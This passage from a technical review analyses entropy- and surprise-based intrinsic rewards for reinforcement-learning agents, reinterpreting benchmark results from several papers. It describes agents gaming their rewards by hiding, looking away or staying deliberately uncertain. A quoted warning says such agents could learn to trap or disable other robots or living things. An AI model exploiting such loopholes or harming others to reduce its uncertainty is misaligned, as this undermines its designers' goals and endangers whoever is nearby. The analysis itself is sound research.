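A random agent doesn't respond to what it sees, but its actions can still have large effects. Hugessen and colleagues report that it catches most of the butterflies on the small Butterflies map. Each catch removes a moving object, so the random agent lowers the entropy of its environment considerably. This means that f measures distance from an agent that has already changed the environment.

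As a result, an agent can get a high f by doing nothing. In the particle example, the entropy is 2.08 nats with an agent that never acts and 1.71 nats with the random agent, so the inactive agent gets an f of about 0.2. In the maze, an agent that stands still from the first step has an entropy of zero and an f of 1, the most an agent can get by lowering the entropy.

Furutanpey and Dustdar report numbers for their own version of the small map, with 6 butterflies and 100 steps. The first five rows of the table give the trained agents' average catches per episode over all of training, including the early period when they acted mostly at random.

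| Agent | Butterflies caught |
|---|---|
| Trained on the task | 4.11 |
| PRIME, Furutanpey and Dustdar's method | 3.47 |
| RND | 3.26 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 |
| Rewarded for disagreement among models | 1.72 |
| Goes to the centre and stays there | 2.45 |
| Random | 2.29 |

In this version, the random agent catches 38% of the butterflies, which is not "most" but is still a lot for an agent with no skill. An agent that goes to the centre and waits does slightly better, because butterflies wander into it. It caught the most of any policy Furutanpey and Dustdar simulated that ignored the butterflies' positions. SMiRL beats the random agent by 18% but the waiting agent by only 11%.

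They also report each agent's best average over 20 consecutive episodes, which is 3.94 catches for SMiRL and 2.99 for the disagreement agent. The random agent's catches vary by about 1.2 from episode to episode, so over the 2,500 episodes of a training run, its best stretch would average about 3 by luck alone. SMiRL's best is clearly above that, but the disagreement agent's is about the same, so it is not evidence of skill.

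RND seeks novelty, yet it caught more butterflies than SMiRL, so catching butterflies may not be a sign of surprise minimisation. RND also found the exit in the maze, which SMiRL almost never did. Unlike Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-maximising agent, RND measures novelty against all its past experience, not just the current episode.

PRIME replaces the choice between high and low surprise with a single reward. It rewards the agent for learning how the environment works and penalises unpredictable transitions, so the agent mainly avoids surprise once it has little left to learn. Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that switching between opposite rewards makes learning harder because the agent's target changes even when the environment doesn't. PRIME did reasonably well in both environments. However, its novelty count includes the number of butterflies still alive, so each catch leads to situations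 that count as new. This steers the agent towards catching butterflies, which makes the catches weaker evidence for the general principle.

### Choosing a baseline

Comparing an agent with a random one helps to rule out luck. But an agent that does nothing is a better baseline for judging how much the agent changed its environment, because it shows what would have happened anyway. Judging how much of the possible control the agent achieved also requires an estimate of the best achievable result, which an oracle provides.

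The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. Suppose an agent tags the particle at step 40, which gives an entropy of 1.33 nats. This is 0.75 nats lower than with doing nothing, and 0.38 nats lower than with the random agent, which tagged the particle at step 60. If an oracle tags the particle at step 20, the agent closed 59% of the gap between doing nothing and the oracle, but 42% of the gap between the random agent and the oracle.

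Each baseline has practical problems. Some environments, including DefendTheCenter, have no action for doing nothing. A random agent's behavior depends on the list of actions, since adding a second button that shoots would make it shoot more often. An oracle's behavior depends on the goal its designer chose. Berseth and colleagues used two oracles in *Tetris*, one trained to avoid dying and one trained to clear rows.

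An oracle can also fall short of the best achievable result, especially if it has to learn. In Furutanpey and Dustdar's maze, the agent trained on the task never found the exit in one of its 15 training runs, so its average best success rate was 93%. RND and the disagreement agent, which received no task reward, both reached 100%.

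## What the agent sees, what it believes and what is true: three different entropies

Suppose an agent faces a blank wall for a whole episode while two particles move around behind it. The agent sees the same image at every step, so its observations have an entropy of zero. Each particle spends equal time in 8 cells, independently of the other, so their positions have a joint entropy of ln 64 = 4.16 nats. The entropy of the agent's belief about the particles depends on its model of the world. It is also 4.16 nats if the model includes two independent particles, each equally likely to be in any of the 8 cells, and zero if the model includes no particles.

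The same episode therefore has an observation entropy, a belief entropy and a true-state entropy. Confusing them matters most when low entropy is used as evidence of control, because an agent can lower its observation entropy just by looking away.

### Friston's bound and the objection to it

If the entropy of an agent's observations reliably followed the entropy of the world, looking away would not help the agent. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle relies on such a link. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, which sets out the theory mathematically, argues that organisms cannot minimise the entropy of hidden states directly, because they have access only to their senses, but can do so indirectly by minimising the entropy of their sensory states.

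The argument needs two assumptions. The map from hidden states to sensory states has to be a diffeomorphism, which is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so that each sensation has exactly one possible cause. The sensitivity of the senses to their causes, given by the map's Jacobian J, also has to be constant. If S is the hidden state and X the observation, a map with an inverse gives

$$H(X) = H(S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln|\det J(S)|\right]$$

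and a constant J makes the last term a constant. For example, a thermometer that produces 3 millivolts per degree has a voltage whose entropy is ln 3 = 1.10 nats above that of the temperature. Anything that lowers one lowers the other by the same amount. Independent noise in the thermometer can only add to the entropy of the voltage, so the voltage then gives an upper bound on the entropy of the temperature.

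The bound fails without these assumptions. If the thermometer sticks at 40 degrees, an agent can get a constant reading by keeping the room hotter than that, however much the temperature varies. If the thermometer instead loses nine-tenths of its sensitivity above 40 degrees, the map from temperature to voltage still has an inverse, but overheating the room lowers the voltage's entropy by ln 10 = 2.30 nats even if the temperature varies as much as before.

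Rhinehart and colleagues object that no real environment satisfies the first assumption, because agents can't perceive anything outside their field of view. In the large TwoRoom, an agent deep in the empty room sees the same patch for all of the roughly 10 billion particle arrangements, so the map has no inverse and the dark-room problem recurs.

### An exact relation between states and observations

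We can work out exactly how far the two entropies differ. Pick a step of the episode at random, and let S be the state and X the observation at that step. Their joint entropy splits in two ways:

$$H(S,X) = H(S) + H(X\mid S) = H(X) + H(S\mid X)$$

Here H(X|S) is the entropy that the observation still has, on average, once we know the state, and H(S|X) is the entropy that the state still has once we know the observation. Rearranging gives

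$$H(S) = H(X) - H(X\mid S) + H(S\mid X)$$

The table applies this to the two particles, where S is only their positions. In the last row, the agent spends equal time at each of 8 places that all look different.

| Situation | Observation entropy | Observation given state | State given observation | True-state entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles move, agent faces a wall | 0 | 0 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
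| Particles move, agent sees one of them | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| Particles move, agent sees both | 4.16 | 0 | 0 | 4.16 |
| Particles frozen, agent walks around | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 | 0 |

Observation entropy ranks the agent facing the wall first, ahead of the one in the room with the frozen particles. It ranks the agent watching both particles last, although the particles behave exactly as they do when the agent faces the wall.

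The rule for splitting a joint entropy also applies to sequences. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Savas, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) uses it to design agents whose routes are hard for an outside observer to predict. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard mathematical model of an environment that the agent sees only in part. The paper proves that an agent with a partial view can never be more unpredictable to the observer than it could be with a full view, when unpredictability is measured by the entropy of the whole sequence of states.

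A full view never lowers the highest entropy an agent can reach. Unlike state-visitation entropy, the entropy of a sequence depends on the order of the visits, so it is zero for a particle that sweeps through its cells in a known order.

### A guarantee in one direction

H(S|X) cannot be negative, so leaving it out of the relation gives a lower bound:

$$H(S) \ge H(X) - H(X\mid S)$$

*The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound for agents that try to visit many states but can see only observations. The proof replaces the total probability of an observation with the part that comes from one state. That part can't be larger than the total, and the amount lost is exactly H(S|X).

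The bound is useful to an agent that seeks high entropy. If its observations have an entropy of 3 nats and sensor noise accounts for 0.5 nats of that, the true states have an entropy of at least 2.5 nats. Zamboni and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, with 16 training runs for each method. When the observations were fairly reliable, agents that maximised observation entropy reached almost as much true-state entropy as an agent trained on the true states. With noisier observations, they still raised observation entropy, but their true-state entropy fell well short. In a third world, where some observations were almost random and others almost exact, penalising the agent for unreliable observations brought it closer to the one trained on the true states.

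Zamboni and colleagues interpret the theorem to mean that the gap between the two entropies is small wherever the observations have low entropy given the state. However, low H(X|S) only limits how far the observation entropy can exceed the true-state entropy. A blank wall looks the same every time, so H(X|S) is zero, yet the true-state entropy is 4.16 nats above the observation entropy. Zamboni and colleagues give a similar example in which every state produces the same observation, so every policy maximises observation entropy equally well, regardless of which true states it visits.

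An agent that claims control through low entropy needs an upper bound, and the relation provides one:

$$H(S) \le H(X) + H(S\mid X)$$

Low observation entropy therefore guarantees low true-state entropy only if H(S|X) is also small. *Embodied inference and spatial cognition*, another account of the free-energy principle, states this condition, saying that minimising sensory entropy is enough if little uncertainty about the hidden states remains once the sensory states are known. This is a weaker and more reasonable requirement than a diffeomorphism, but whether it holds depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent turns to face the wall, H(S|X) is no longer small.

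### What memory adds

H(S|X) measures how uncertain an agent is about the state when it uses only its current observation. An agent with a memory can be less uncertain. If it watches a particle bounce steadily between two walls and then turns away, the particle is no longer in its current image, but the agent can still work out where it is.

A belief combines the current observation with this memory. At each step, the agent uses its model to predict how its old belief changes, multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of getting the new observation in that state, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Even seeing nothing can be informative. Suppose a stationary particle is equally likely to be in any of 8 cells, and the agent sees that two of them are empty. The other six now have a probability of 1/6 each, and the belief entropy falls from ln 8 = 2.08 to ln 6 = 1.79 nats.

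*InfoChess* (2026) tracks belief entropy in a board game where fog hides part of the board and each player must infer where the opponent's king is. The simplest players treat every fogged square as equally likely to hold the king, so their belief entropy is the logarithm of the number of fogged squares. If the fog shrinks from 40 squares to 20, their belief entropy falls by 0.69 nats, even if the king hasn't moved. *InfoChess* keeps this quantity separate from "oracle metrics", which use the hidden state directly.

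### The hallucination problem

Beliefs contain more information than single observations, so they could be a better substitute for the true state. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, tries this for agents that seek high entropy. At each step, the method draws a state at random from the agent's belief. It then rewards the agent for the entropy of these "believed states" over the episode.

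The agent can raise this reward by staying uncertain about its state. If it stands still in one of 8 cells without knowing which, its believed states are spread over all 8, so their entropy is close to 2.08 nats in a long episode. Zamboni and colleagues call this the hallucination problem and address it by subtracting a penalty proportional to the entropy of each belief. An agent that visits the 8 cells equally often and always knows its position also gets 2.08 nats, but incurs no penalty.

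The problem comes from scoring one episode at a time. If the beliefs are correct, their average over many episodes equals the true state-visitation distribution. But averaging over episodes would hide that the agent never moved, and it would not correct wrong beliefs.

The experiments used grids of 25 or 36 cells. Depending on the version, the agent received a noisy reading of its position, the number of the room it was in, or only which half of the grid it was in. Zamboni and colleagues judged every agent by its true-state entropy, whichever entropy it had been trained to maximize. When the agent's moves always worked and its readings had little noise, all the methods did about equally well. As the observations got worse, agents rewarded for observation entropy did worse, while those rewarded for the entropy of their believed states still did well.

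The penalty always either sped up learning or improved the final result. It helped especially when one move in ten failed and sent the agent in a different, random direction. It also made the method more robust to random errors added to the beliefs. In one extreme case, the agent with the penalty even did slightly better than the agent trained on the true states.

### Uncertain beliefs and changing beliefs

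An agent that seeks low entropy can aim just to be certain at every moment, like the one that watched the goat, or it can also aim to keep its beliefs from changing, like the one that built a fence. Let qₜ be the agent's belief at step t, and let q̄, the latent visitation, be the average of its beliefs over the episode. The belief entropy H(qₜ) measures how unsure the agent is at step t. The latent-visitation entropy H(q̄) depends both on how unsure the agent is during the episode and on how much its beliefs change.

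The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence makes the connection precise. It measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only if they are the same. Averaging the divergence of each belief from q̄ gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\bar q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_z q_t(z)\ln\frac{q_t(z)}{\bar q(z)} = H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}H(q_t)$$

because the terms with ln qₜ add up to the negative of the mean belief entropy, and averaging the terms with ln q̄ turns qₜ into q̄. Latent-visitation entropy is therefore the mean belief entropy plus the mean divergence, or how unsure the agent is plus how much its beliefs move.

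An agent that watches a particle spend equal time in each of 8 cells always knows where the particle is, so its mean belief entropy is zero. The latent-visitation entropy is 2.08 nats, all of it from the particle's movement. If the agent freezes the particle at the start and knows where it stopped, both entropies are zero.

### Four rewards from one belief

Rhinehart and colleagues took their inspiration from Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment about a tiny being that watches gas molecules and works a door to sort them into one side of a container. The demon needs information about the molecules and uses it to confine them. If it shuts a molecule that roamed over 8 cells into 4 of them, the entropy of the molecule's position falls from 2.08 to 1.39 nats. Rhinehart and colleagues describe their use of the link to thermodynamics as informal, but they wanted rewards that would lead an agent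 to do both things. They defined four:

- **Certainty** is −H(qₜ). It rewards the agent for knowing the current state and doesn't penalise changes that the agent can predict.
- **Niche creation** is the average of ln q̄(z) over the states z in the current belief. It is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs, and it rewards the agent for believing what it has believed before.
- **State information gain** measures how far the new belief is from what the model predicted before the new observation. It rewards the agent for seeing things it couldn't predict.
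- **IC2**, short for Intrinsic Control via Information Capture, is −KL(qₜ‖q̄). It rewards the agent for a belief close to its average belief.

In practice, q̄ can average only the beliefs up to the current step, so the reward for stability rises gradually. Suppose an agent watches a particle move evenly through 8 cells and tags it at step 20. One step later, the particle's final cell makes up 17% of the average belief, so the IC2 reward is ln 0.17, or about −1.8. By step 100, the cell's share is 82.5% and the reward is −0.19.

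Rhinehart and colleagues plotted the rewards over the first 20 steps of selected episodes in OneRoomCapture3D and found a similar pattern. As the agent approached the box to trap it against a wall, niche creation and IC2 fell, and they rose once the box was trapped. Freezing the box kept state information gain low, but the other three rewards were high. If the agent only turned to look at the box, every reward except certainty was relatively low.

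As written, the formula for state information gain can give a positive value even when the agent learns nothing. It compares the new belief with a separate prediction for each possible previous state, then averages the results. Suppose an unseen particle is in one of two cells with equal probability, and at each step it stays put with a probability of 90%. If the agent doesn't look, it learns nothing, but the formula gives 0.51 nats because each separate prediction is more confident than the belief.

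### The top reward for knowing nothing

Rhinehart and colleagues set out to minimise latent-visitation entropy. Niche creation does this when q̄ is taken over the whole episode, because its average is then −H(q̄). IC2, their main method, adds the mean belief entropy back as a bonus. They included it to encourage exploration, so that the agent might find a broader niche, but it also rewards the agent for being uncertain about the latent state.

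The table shows the averages for one particle that moves evenly among 8 cells until something stops it. The average certainty, niche creation and IC2 rewards are the negatives of the first three columns, so lower numbers there mean higher rewards.

| Situation | Mean belief entropy | Latent-visitation entropy | Mean KL divergence | True-state entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the start, location known | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
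| Watched, then tagged at step 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Watched but never tagged | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Never seen, could be anywhere | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Missing from the agent's model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.08 |

A KL divergence can't be negative, so zero is the best possible IC2 reward. An agent that never sees the particle earns zero at every step, because its belief is equally vague throughout. An agent that froze the particle at the start and knows exactly where it is can't earn more.

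This loophole is available from the start in TwoRoom, where the particles begin in random positions. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the particle for 20 steps, then finds and tags it. Its average IC2 reward is −0.39, or −0.38 with the running average, so it would have received more reward by never looking. Finding the particle gives a higher reward than never looking under both niche creation (−0.80 against −2.08) and certainty (−0.42 against −2.08).

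The method's main protection is that the model also learns from a second policy, which Rhinehart and colleagues train purely to explore. This policy earns a reward when seven versions of the model disagree about what will happen next, which sends it towards things the model predicts badly, such as moving objects. In each round of training, it and the control policy each collect 20 episodes for the model to learn from. Even if the control policy hides from the particles, the model still learns that they exist and how they move.

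This protects best against the case in the last row of the table, where the model leaves the particle out. It protects less against the case where the model includes a particle that the agent never sees, since an accurate model would give the same vague belief at every step. A learned belief is probably less steady, because the model represents it with five sampled latent states. It can therefore fluctuate from step to step even when nothing new comes into view, and each fluctuation lowers the IC2 reward. The agents trained on IC2 did seek out and stop the particles, so the loophole did not determine what they learned in these experiments.

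### Why the metric has to use the true state

In the last row of the table, only the true-state entropy of 2.08 nats reveals the particle that the agent's model leaves out.

Entropies computed from learned models also have no common scale. The latent state that Rhinehart and colleagues use has 16 variables with 16 possible values each, so its entropy can be as high as 16 × ln 16 = 44.4 nats. Doubling the number of variables would double this maximum without changing anything in the room. Two agents with separately trained models may divide the same world into different latent states. A random agent or a scripted oracle has no learned beliefs, so it has no such entropy to compare.

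Belief entropy is still worth reporting alongside true-state entropy. Suppose a particle gets stuck at step 20 without being tagged, out of the agent's sight. Its true-state entropy is 0.80 nats, the same as if the agent had tagged it. But the agent's belief entropy stays at 2.08 nats if its model doesn't allow for particles getting stuck. If the agent had watched the particle and tagged it, its belief entropy would be zero.

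## The 2021 experiment that used all three measures

Rhinehart and colleagues scored the same kinds of agent on outcome counts and visibility and, in two of their three environments, on the entropy of the objects' true positions. The measures often disagreed, and most of what we can learn about the agents comes from those disagreements.

### Nine agents

The experiment tested whether a reward computed from an agent's beliefs brings moving objects under control better than earlier methods that also aim at stability. It also examined what behaviour each belief-based reward produces.

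Four agents each learned from a different belief-based reward: IC2, niche creation, certainty and state information gain. A fifth, the combined agent, learned from the sum of niche creation and information gain. For comparison, Rhinehart and colleagues trained a SMiRL agent, which earned reward for familiar images instead of familiar beliefs, and an empowerment agent, whose reward was an estimate of how much its actions could affect what it would see. They also included a random agent and an oracle. The oracle was a script except in DefendTheCenter, where it was a neural network trained on the game's own reward.

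They evaluated three separately trained copies of each agent, for 50 episodes per copy, after 5 million steps (50,000 episodes of TwoRoom or 10,000 of DefendTheCenter). The control policies weren't trained on experience from the exploration policy that helped to train the world model, so each agent had to learn from its own experience how tagging or shooting affected its reward.

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues had presented the method earlier in 2021 in a workshop paper, *Intrinsic Control of Variational Beliefs in Dynamic Partially-Observed Visual Environments*. The numbers in the tables below come from the full paper, which prints each average on its bar in a chart.

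### TwoRoom: watching, hiding and stopping

| Agent | Locked (small) | In view (small) | Entropy (small) | Locked (large) | In view (large) | Entropy (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 66% | 0.22 | 58% | 46% | 3.13 |
| Combined | 92% | 94% | 0.33 | 67% | 50% | 2.83 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 46% | 1.06 | 0% | 0% | 3.32 |
| Certainty | 6% | 1% | 1.86 | 0% | 0% | 3.32 |
| Information gain | 0% | 55% | 1.95 | 26% | 23% | 3.58 |
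| SMiRL | 25% | 27% | 1.52 | 11% | 9% | 3.42 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 46% | 1.95 | 0% | 0% | 3.32 |
| Random | 61% | 28% | 1.19 | 27% | 14% | 3.40 |
| Oracle | 98% | 91% | 0.13 | 89% | 46% | 1.02 |

In the small version, IC2 and the combined agent were the best by both lock count and entropy. They typically stopped both particles within a few steps, which left very little entropy.

The information-gain agent kept 55% of the particles in view, about twice as many as the random agent, and stopped none of them. The certainty agent had similar results on locks and entropy, stopping 6% of the particles, but it had only 1% of them in view. Only visibility distinguishes the information-gain agent, which was watching the particles, from the certainty agent, which was avoiding them.

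Rhinehart and colleagues describe SMiRL as an agent that hides, and one of their example episodes shows it in the dark room. The averages support this description less clearly than their summary suggests. In the small version, SMiRL saw particles about as often as the random agent did but stopped far fewer of them. In the large version, it also saw fewer.

In the large version, the niche-creation, certainty and empowerment agents hid most thoroughly, seeing a particle 0% of the time to the nearest percentage point. This casts doubt on the idea that rewarding an agent for its beliefs solves the dark-room problem. With an accurate world model, niche creation and certainty both give more reward for finding a particle than for never looking. Either the learned model lost track of the unseen particles, or training never led these two agents to the better behaviour. We can't tell which from the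 averages. IC2 did look for particles, even though its formula gives the highest reward for a belief that stays equally vague.

The oracle's figures suggest that "locked" refers to an average over the episode's steps rather than to the end of the episode. In the small version, an entropy of 0.13 nats means that both particles had typically stopped by about the third step. The share locked at the end would then be 100%, but the printed figure is 98%, which is about what an average over 100 steps would give. If so, IC2's 58% in the large version could mean that it stopped all five particles, at step 42 on average, rather than that it missed two of them.

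### Why stopping particles could raise the entropy

In the large version, the three agents that stopped nothing have an entropy of 3.32 nats, while the information-gain agent, which has 26% of the particles locked, has 3.58. SMiRL and the random agent also stopped some particles and have entropies above 3.32. If lower entropy means more control, the agents that stopped particles had less control than the three that never found one.

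A likely explanation is that the particles repeat themselves. A particle that bounces back and forth along a line of 15 cells is back where it started, moving in the same direction, after 28 steps. If all five do this, their joint arrangement also repeats every 28 steps. Over 100 steps, 16 arrangements then occur four times each and 12 occur three times each, so the entropy is

$$H = -16\times 0.04\ln 0.04 - 12\times 0.03\ln 0.03 \approx 3.32$$

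which is the printed value. The same reasoning, applied to two particles on lines of 5 cells that start at random points in their cycles, gives 1.95 nats for the small version. That also matches.

If an agent tags one of the five particles halfway through the episode, the other four keep moving as before. Nearly every arrangement after the tag is new, because the tagged particle was somewhere else whenever the others were in those positions earlier. This almost doubles the number of arrangements in the episode and raises the entropy to about 3.9 nats. If an agent stopped three particles on the first step, the entropy would still be about 3.3 nats, because two moving particles usually take 28 steps to repeat.

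The joint entropy doesn't fall much until nearly all of the particles have stopped, so it is a reasonable test of whether the agent stopped all of them but a poor measure of partial progress. IC2's score is only 0.19 nats below that of the agents that did nothing, which badly understates the difference in their behavior. Adding up the entropies of the individual particles would avoid this problem, since stopping one particle early lowers its own entropy regardless of the others.

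### OneRoomCapture3D: the trapped box

| Agent | Box captured | Box in view | Entropy of box position |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 73% | 67% | −0.96 |
| Combined | 84% | 88% | −0.06 |
| Niche creation | 39% | 1% | 1.15 |
| Certainty | 29% | 16% | 0.66 |
| Information gain | 57% | 54% | 0.97 |
| SMiRL | 46% | 20% | 0.97 |
| Empowerment | 49% | 22% | −0.02 |
| Random | 54% | 16% | 0.12 |
| Oracle | 95% | 96% | −2.58 |

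The combined agent captured the box for more of the time than IC2 did, but the box's entropy was lower with IC2, mostly because of how each agent caught it. IC2 tended to walk up to the box and freeze it, while the combined agent tended to trap it against a wall without using the freeze action. Both count as captures, but a trapped box keeps bouncing, which raises the entropy.

The combined agent scored much better on capture than on entropy. It closed 73% of the gap between the random agent and the oracle on capture but only 7% on entropy, while IC2 closed 46% on capture and 40% on entropy. Judged on entropy alone, the combined agent would seem to affect the box about as much as the empowerment agent did, and hardly more than the random agent.

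Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the combined agent leaves the box some room to move because a moving box keeps supplying information gain. This fits the reward, but they did not test the hypothesis. They also note that some of the combined agent's runs trained less well, which hurt its capture score more than its entropy. That can't explain why its capture score is the higher of the two. If anything, it suggests that the successful runs were further ahead on capture than the average shows.

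Part of the entropy gap may come from the Gaussian estimate, which can be too high when the box ends up against a wall, where the combined agent traps it. Averaging also favours agents that sometimes freeze the box very early, because a few episodes with almost no movement can lower the average a lot.

The capture count is flawed too, because it includes captures that take no skill. The random agent captured the box 54% of the time. The niche-creation agent captured it 39% of the time but had it in view only 1% of the time, so it is very unlikely to have been pinning the box on purpose. The information-gain agent had the box in view for more than half of the episode. Its capture rate was 57%, which is weak evidence of control because it is barely higher than the random agent's.

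### DefendTheCenter: shooting and staring

| Agent | Monsters killed | Monsters in view | Game return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 28.20 | 0.94 | 2,506.4 |
| Combined | 0.00 | 1.16 | 1,964.4 |
| Niche creation | 10.00 | 0.75 | 2,182.0 |
| Certainty | 7.20 | 0.92 | 1,958.0 |
| Information gain | 0.20 | 1.15 | 1,928.6 |
| SMiRL | 7.58 | 0.89 | 1,918.7 |
| Empowerment | 16.20 | 0.86 | 2,161.8 |
| Random | 14.20 | 0.90 | 2,113.8 |
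| Oracle | 28.00 | 0.80 | 2,550.8 |

IC2 killed as many monsters as the oracle, which had trained on the game's reward, and twice as many as the random agent. It typically kept turning in one direction and shot the monsters as they came into view. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty bonus in IC2's reward, which they think makes the agent search for surprising monsters instead of settling down after the first few.

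The information-gain agent turned until a monster was close and then swung its view back and forth across it. A nearby monster fills much of the image and moves unpredictably, so it provides a steady reward that would end if the agent killed it. In a recording from DefendTheLine, a related scenario, the information gain is high when a monster appears nearby and low when a monster vanishes after being shot, as the model predicted it would.

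The combined agent behaved in much the same way and killed nothing. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that information gain outweighed niche creation in the sum. Their summary of the results is wrong about the combined agent in this game. It describes both IC2 and the combined agent as having a high degree of control over every environment, including finding and shooting the monsters.

The niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see at the start, then alternated between turning left and right, which kept its view on the area it had just cleared. It had the fewest monsters in view of any agent, which suggests that it was aiming to keep monsters out of view and had largely succeeded after the first few shots. The kill count alone would make it look like a poor shot, since it killed fewer monsters than the random agent. The certainty agent did something similar with less success.

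The number of monsters in view is a weak measure of the other agents' control. IC2 and the random agent have nearly the same number in view despite very different kill counts, and the oracle has the second-lowest number, partly because an agent that shoots well leaves fewer monsters to see.

The kill counts and returns don't fit the standard version of the game, which supplies 26 rounds and gives one point per kill. With 26 rounds, an agent shouldn't be able to kill 28 monsters, and at one point per kill, it couldn't earn a return of 2,506. The version in the experiment must have had more ammunition and a different scoring rule. The return is also less closely tied to kills than the standard score would be. The niche-creation agent earned more than the empowerment agent with six fewer kills, and the combined agent earned more than SMiRL without killing anything.

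### How strong the evidence is

The random agent beat five of the seven trained agents on locks in both versions of TwoRoom and on kills in DefendTheCenter, and it beat four on captures. Most of the rewards therefore produced less control, as measured by these counts, than acting at random. This isn't a failure of training if the agent prefers to watch or hide. But a reward's connection to control has to be demonstrated by results like these, and these results didn't demonstrate it for most of the rewards.

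Switching from SMiRL's images to niche creation's beliefs brought no clear improvement by itself. Niche creation did better than SMiRL in the small TwoRoom (50% against 25%) and in DefendTheCenter (10 kills against 7.58), but worse in the large TwoRoom (0% against 11%) and on captures (39% against 46%). The large gains came when Rhinehart and colleagues added a second term, either IC2's bonus for uncertainty or the information gain in the combined reward, though the information gain backfired in DefendTheCenter.

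Three trained copies of each agent are a small sample for such fine-grained conclusions. The 150 test episodes don't make up for that, because episodes played by the same copy are not independent. If two copies of an agent always captured the box and the third never did, the average would be 67%. The standard error would be about 4 percentage points if we treated the 150 episodes as independent, but 33 points if we treated each copy as one result. The uneven training of the combined agent shows that copies could differ in practice.

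The DefendTheCenter averages may come from even fewer episodes. Eight of the nine kill counts are exact multiples of 0.2, as any average of whole numbers over five episodes must be. An average over 150 episodes would be a multiple of 0.2 only about once in 30 times. IC2's lead over the random agent is probably still too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 14.2 and 16.2 kills means very little.

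The choice of environments matters more than the sample size. Rhinehart and colleagues built TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D for this study, and stopping an object with the tag action also removes its future entropy. An agent seeking a low-entropy world therefore needs to learn to use only one button, and pressing it also raises the lock count. If the button instead let the agent choose each particle's direction, the agent could steer all five particles, which is a good deal of control by most people's standards, and still finish with no locks and high entropy.

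The comparison therefore tests how well each reward produces one kind of control, which some of the rewards were never meant to produce. DefendTheCenter is a fairer test because it existed before the experiment, but it isn't neutral either, since shooting a monster also removes something unpredictable.

Within these limits, the case for IC2 is good. It was the only trained agent that clearly beat the random agent on the outcome count in all four tests. It came second in two of them, both times behind the agent that killed nothing in DefendTheCenter.

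### The authors' warning

Rhinehart and colleagues write that their method may be undesirable in two situations. If several robots with rewards of this kind shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because a robot that can't move is no longer a source of uncertainty. If such an agent acted among living things without safeguards, it might learn to trap or destroy them too. They make an exception for an agent that expects cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more in the long run.

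If a cat replaced the box in OneRoomCapture3D, an agent that pinned it against the wall for the whole episode would get a capture rate of 100%, full visibility if it faced the cat, and a low entropy. The metrics would record this as success because they don't measure whether the agent should have left the object alone. Measuring that would require a separate test, such as adding objects that the agent ought not to disturb and counting how often it does. The experiment included no such objects, so its results can't show how readily the agents would harm something.

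### What later work took up

Later researchers seem to have made little direct use of IC2 or its full set of metrics. Hugessen and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that minimising surprise can work in environments with random events, and their Butterflies task has much in common with tagging. Glen Berseth co-wrote both papers.

These agents receive a map of the whole environment instead of a limited view, so visibility would be 100% for all of them. An agent can still avoid surprise by standing still, as the surprise-minimising agent did in the maze, but it can't remove a butterfly's movements from its observations by turning away, so the problem that IC2 was designed to solve doesn't arise.

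Furutanpey and Dustdar go further in the same direction with their method, PRIME. They start from a formula in active inference, the branch of free-energy theory that deals with choosing actions. The formula includes one term for learning about the current state and another for learning how the environment works. PRIME drops the first term because its agents see the full state. That term corresponds to the state information gain that made agents stare at monsters in the 2021 experiment.

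Zamboni and colleagues kept the limited view, but their agents try to increase the entropy of their own positions, so the results provide no evidence about whether an agent can bring other objects to rest.

The closest continuation of the belief-based rewards may be *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), which compares novelty, information gain and empowerment, all computed from a world model's latent states instead of from observations or true states. It also combines information gain with empowerment in two ways, as a sum and as a product. That choice bears on the combined agent's trouble in DefendTheCenter. In a sum, a large information gain can make up for a complete lack of the other quantity, which is roughly what seems to have happened there. In a product, if either factor is zero, so is the reward. (Niche creation would need rescaling first, because it is never positive.)

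In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) object that the usual information-based motivations depend on variables the designer picks, which introduces bias. The objection applies fairly strongly to the 2021 entropy metric, which covers only the positions of the moving objects because the researchers decided those were what mattered. It applies less to IC2's reward, since the model learns its own latent variables. Shah and Tiomkin propose rewarding an agent for the rate at which it produces information in a way it can control. A simulated humanoid trained only on this reward learned to get up and stay upright. This example concerns control of the agent's own body, so it doesn't show whether the reward would lead an agent to deal with particles or monsters.

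Viteri and colleagues propose comparing how well two policies explore by asking whether a record of what happened under one could be used to simulate what would have happened under the other, whichever possible world is the real one. This standard doesn't depend on whether the agent stops anything. Suppose a particle moves according to one of two rules, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent that watches for long enough can identify the rule and then work out what any other agent would have seen. An agent that freezes the particle on the first step has only a record of a motionless particle, from which nobody can work out how it would have moved. By this standard, the agent that watches without freezing the particle is the better explorer.

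## Empowerment: measuring what the agent could bring about

Empowerment measures what an agent could bring about from its current situation, whether or not it does so. Outcome counts, visibility and state-visitation entropy instead describe what happened in a past episode.

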